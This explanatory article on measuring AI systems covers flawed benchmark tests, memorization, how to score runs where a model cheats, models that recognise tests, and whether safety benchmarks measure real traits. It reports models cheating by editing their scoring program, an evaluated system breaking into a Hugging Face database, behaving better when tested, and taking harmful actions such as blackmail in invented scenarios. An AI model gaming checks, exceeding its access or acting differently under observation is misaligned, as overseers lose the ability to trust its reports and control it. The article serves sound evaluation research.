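SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was long a standard test of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution except the one their writers had in mind, a flawless programmer would score about 84%. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI had picked the 138 as the most likely to be faulty.

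These flaws do more harm than random label errors because leading models had been trained on some of the problems, as OpenAI also found. A model that has memorized the accepted solution can pass a test that a more skilled model fails. Near the top of the ranking, a higher score may therefore reflect memorization rather than skill, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

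An evaluator can look for faults in a test by having an expert read a random sample of the items a strong model fails, along with some it passes. The passed items matter because developers don't complain when a test accepts wrong answers.

### Runs in which the model cheats

A model may also pass a sound test by cheating, for example by editing the program that scores it. Transluce mentions an extreme case from 2026, in which an OpenAI system under evaluation broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

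When a model cheats on a task, the evaluator must decide how to score the run, and that choice can determine the result. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. It calls this the model's time horizon. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust.

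A simpler example shows how the choice works. Out of 100 tasks, a model solves 60 honestly, cheats on 25 and fails 15.

| How cheating counts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As failure | 60% |
| As success | 85% |
| Left out | 80% |

For a customer who needs working software, 60% is the relevant figure. It may understate what the model could do, since the model might have solved some of the 25 tasks without cheating. Leaving those tasks out probably overstates its ability, because a model is more likely to cheat on tasks that are hard for it. Reporting all three counts lets readers choose the figure that fits their question.

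### Models that recognise a test

Test results carry over to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. If it recognises 80% of the test scenarios and behaves perfectly in those, a measured failure rate of 2% corresponds to 10% in ordinary use. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around 2% without correcting the error.

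UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found no sabotage of research when it tested three Anthropic models from 2025. But it also found that models can tell alignment tests from real use when prompted, and it acknowledges that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. The result is therefore evidence about the tested scenarios and doesn't prove that the models would never sabotage research.

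Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic acknowledges. The company earlier found that models took harmful actions in invented scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage, and it has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. Either better behaviour or greater familiarity with the scenarios could explain this progress. Testing models on scenarios they have not encountered could help evaluators distinguish between these explanations.

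Studying real sessions largely avoids the problem, which is one reason Transluce used them. But the evaluator cannot choose the tasks, and the most dangerous situations are rare or absent. Invented scenarios are still the only safe way to test what an agent would do with access to a power grid.

### What a benchmark score measures

Even if a test is sound and models neither cheat on it nor recognize it, its scores may not be a valid measure of a property such as honesty. Evaluators can investigate this by checking whether models that do well on one honesty test also do well on others, as they should if the tests measure the same trait. They can also check whether the scores predict honesty in real use, and whether they simply follow some other property, such as general ability.

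*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) compares 24 leading models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, in categories such as honesty and corrigibility (whether a model accepts correction). A judge model, checked against human judgments, scored the responses. Models that did well on some behaviours tended to do well on others. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying causes of many related scores, found a general factor that accounts for much of the variation.

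This factor could be a general tendency to behave well, but there are other possible explanations. More capable models may understand the scenarios better, a problem the paper also raises about other safety benchmarks, or they may recognise the scenarios as tests. The judge may also favour a certain style in all 37 areas. And 24 models are a small sample for a factor analysis of 37 scores. The first explanation would be more convincing if the factor predicted failures in real sessions, even among models of similar ability.

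Narrow claims need less support than broad ones. The claim that an agent deleted files without permission in 2% of sessions like those sampled depends on the sample and the labels, while the claim that the agent is safe also depends on every behaviour that nobody measured.

| Measurement | What it estimates | What the evaluator needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness on checkable tasks | How often answers are right, or instructions followed, on similar tasks | Sound tests or reference answers, and a rule for cheating | Tone, usefulness and questions without a checkable answer |
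| Effect of one change in a prompt | How much the change alters the model's answers | Paired prompts and a plain repeat to measure random variation | Whether either answer is right |
| Rate of a defined behaviour | How often it occurs in similar sessions | A clear definition, a fixed denominator and labels with known error rates | Behaviours nobody defined, and situations missing from the sample |
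| Calibration | How closely confidence matches accuracy | Known answers and a probability for each response | Whether the model knows much, and how sure it sounds in ordinary prose |
| Change between two versions | How much an update changed a score | The same prompts, settings and scoring for both versions | Changes that no prompt tests, and whether either version is good enough |
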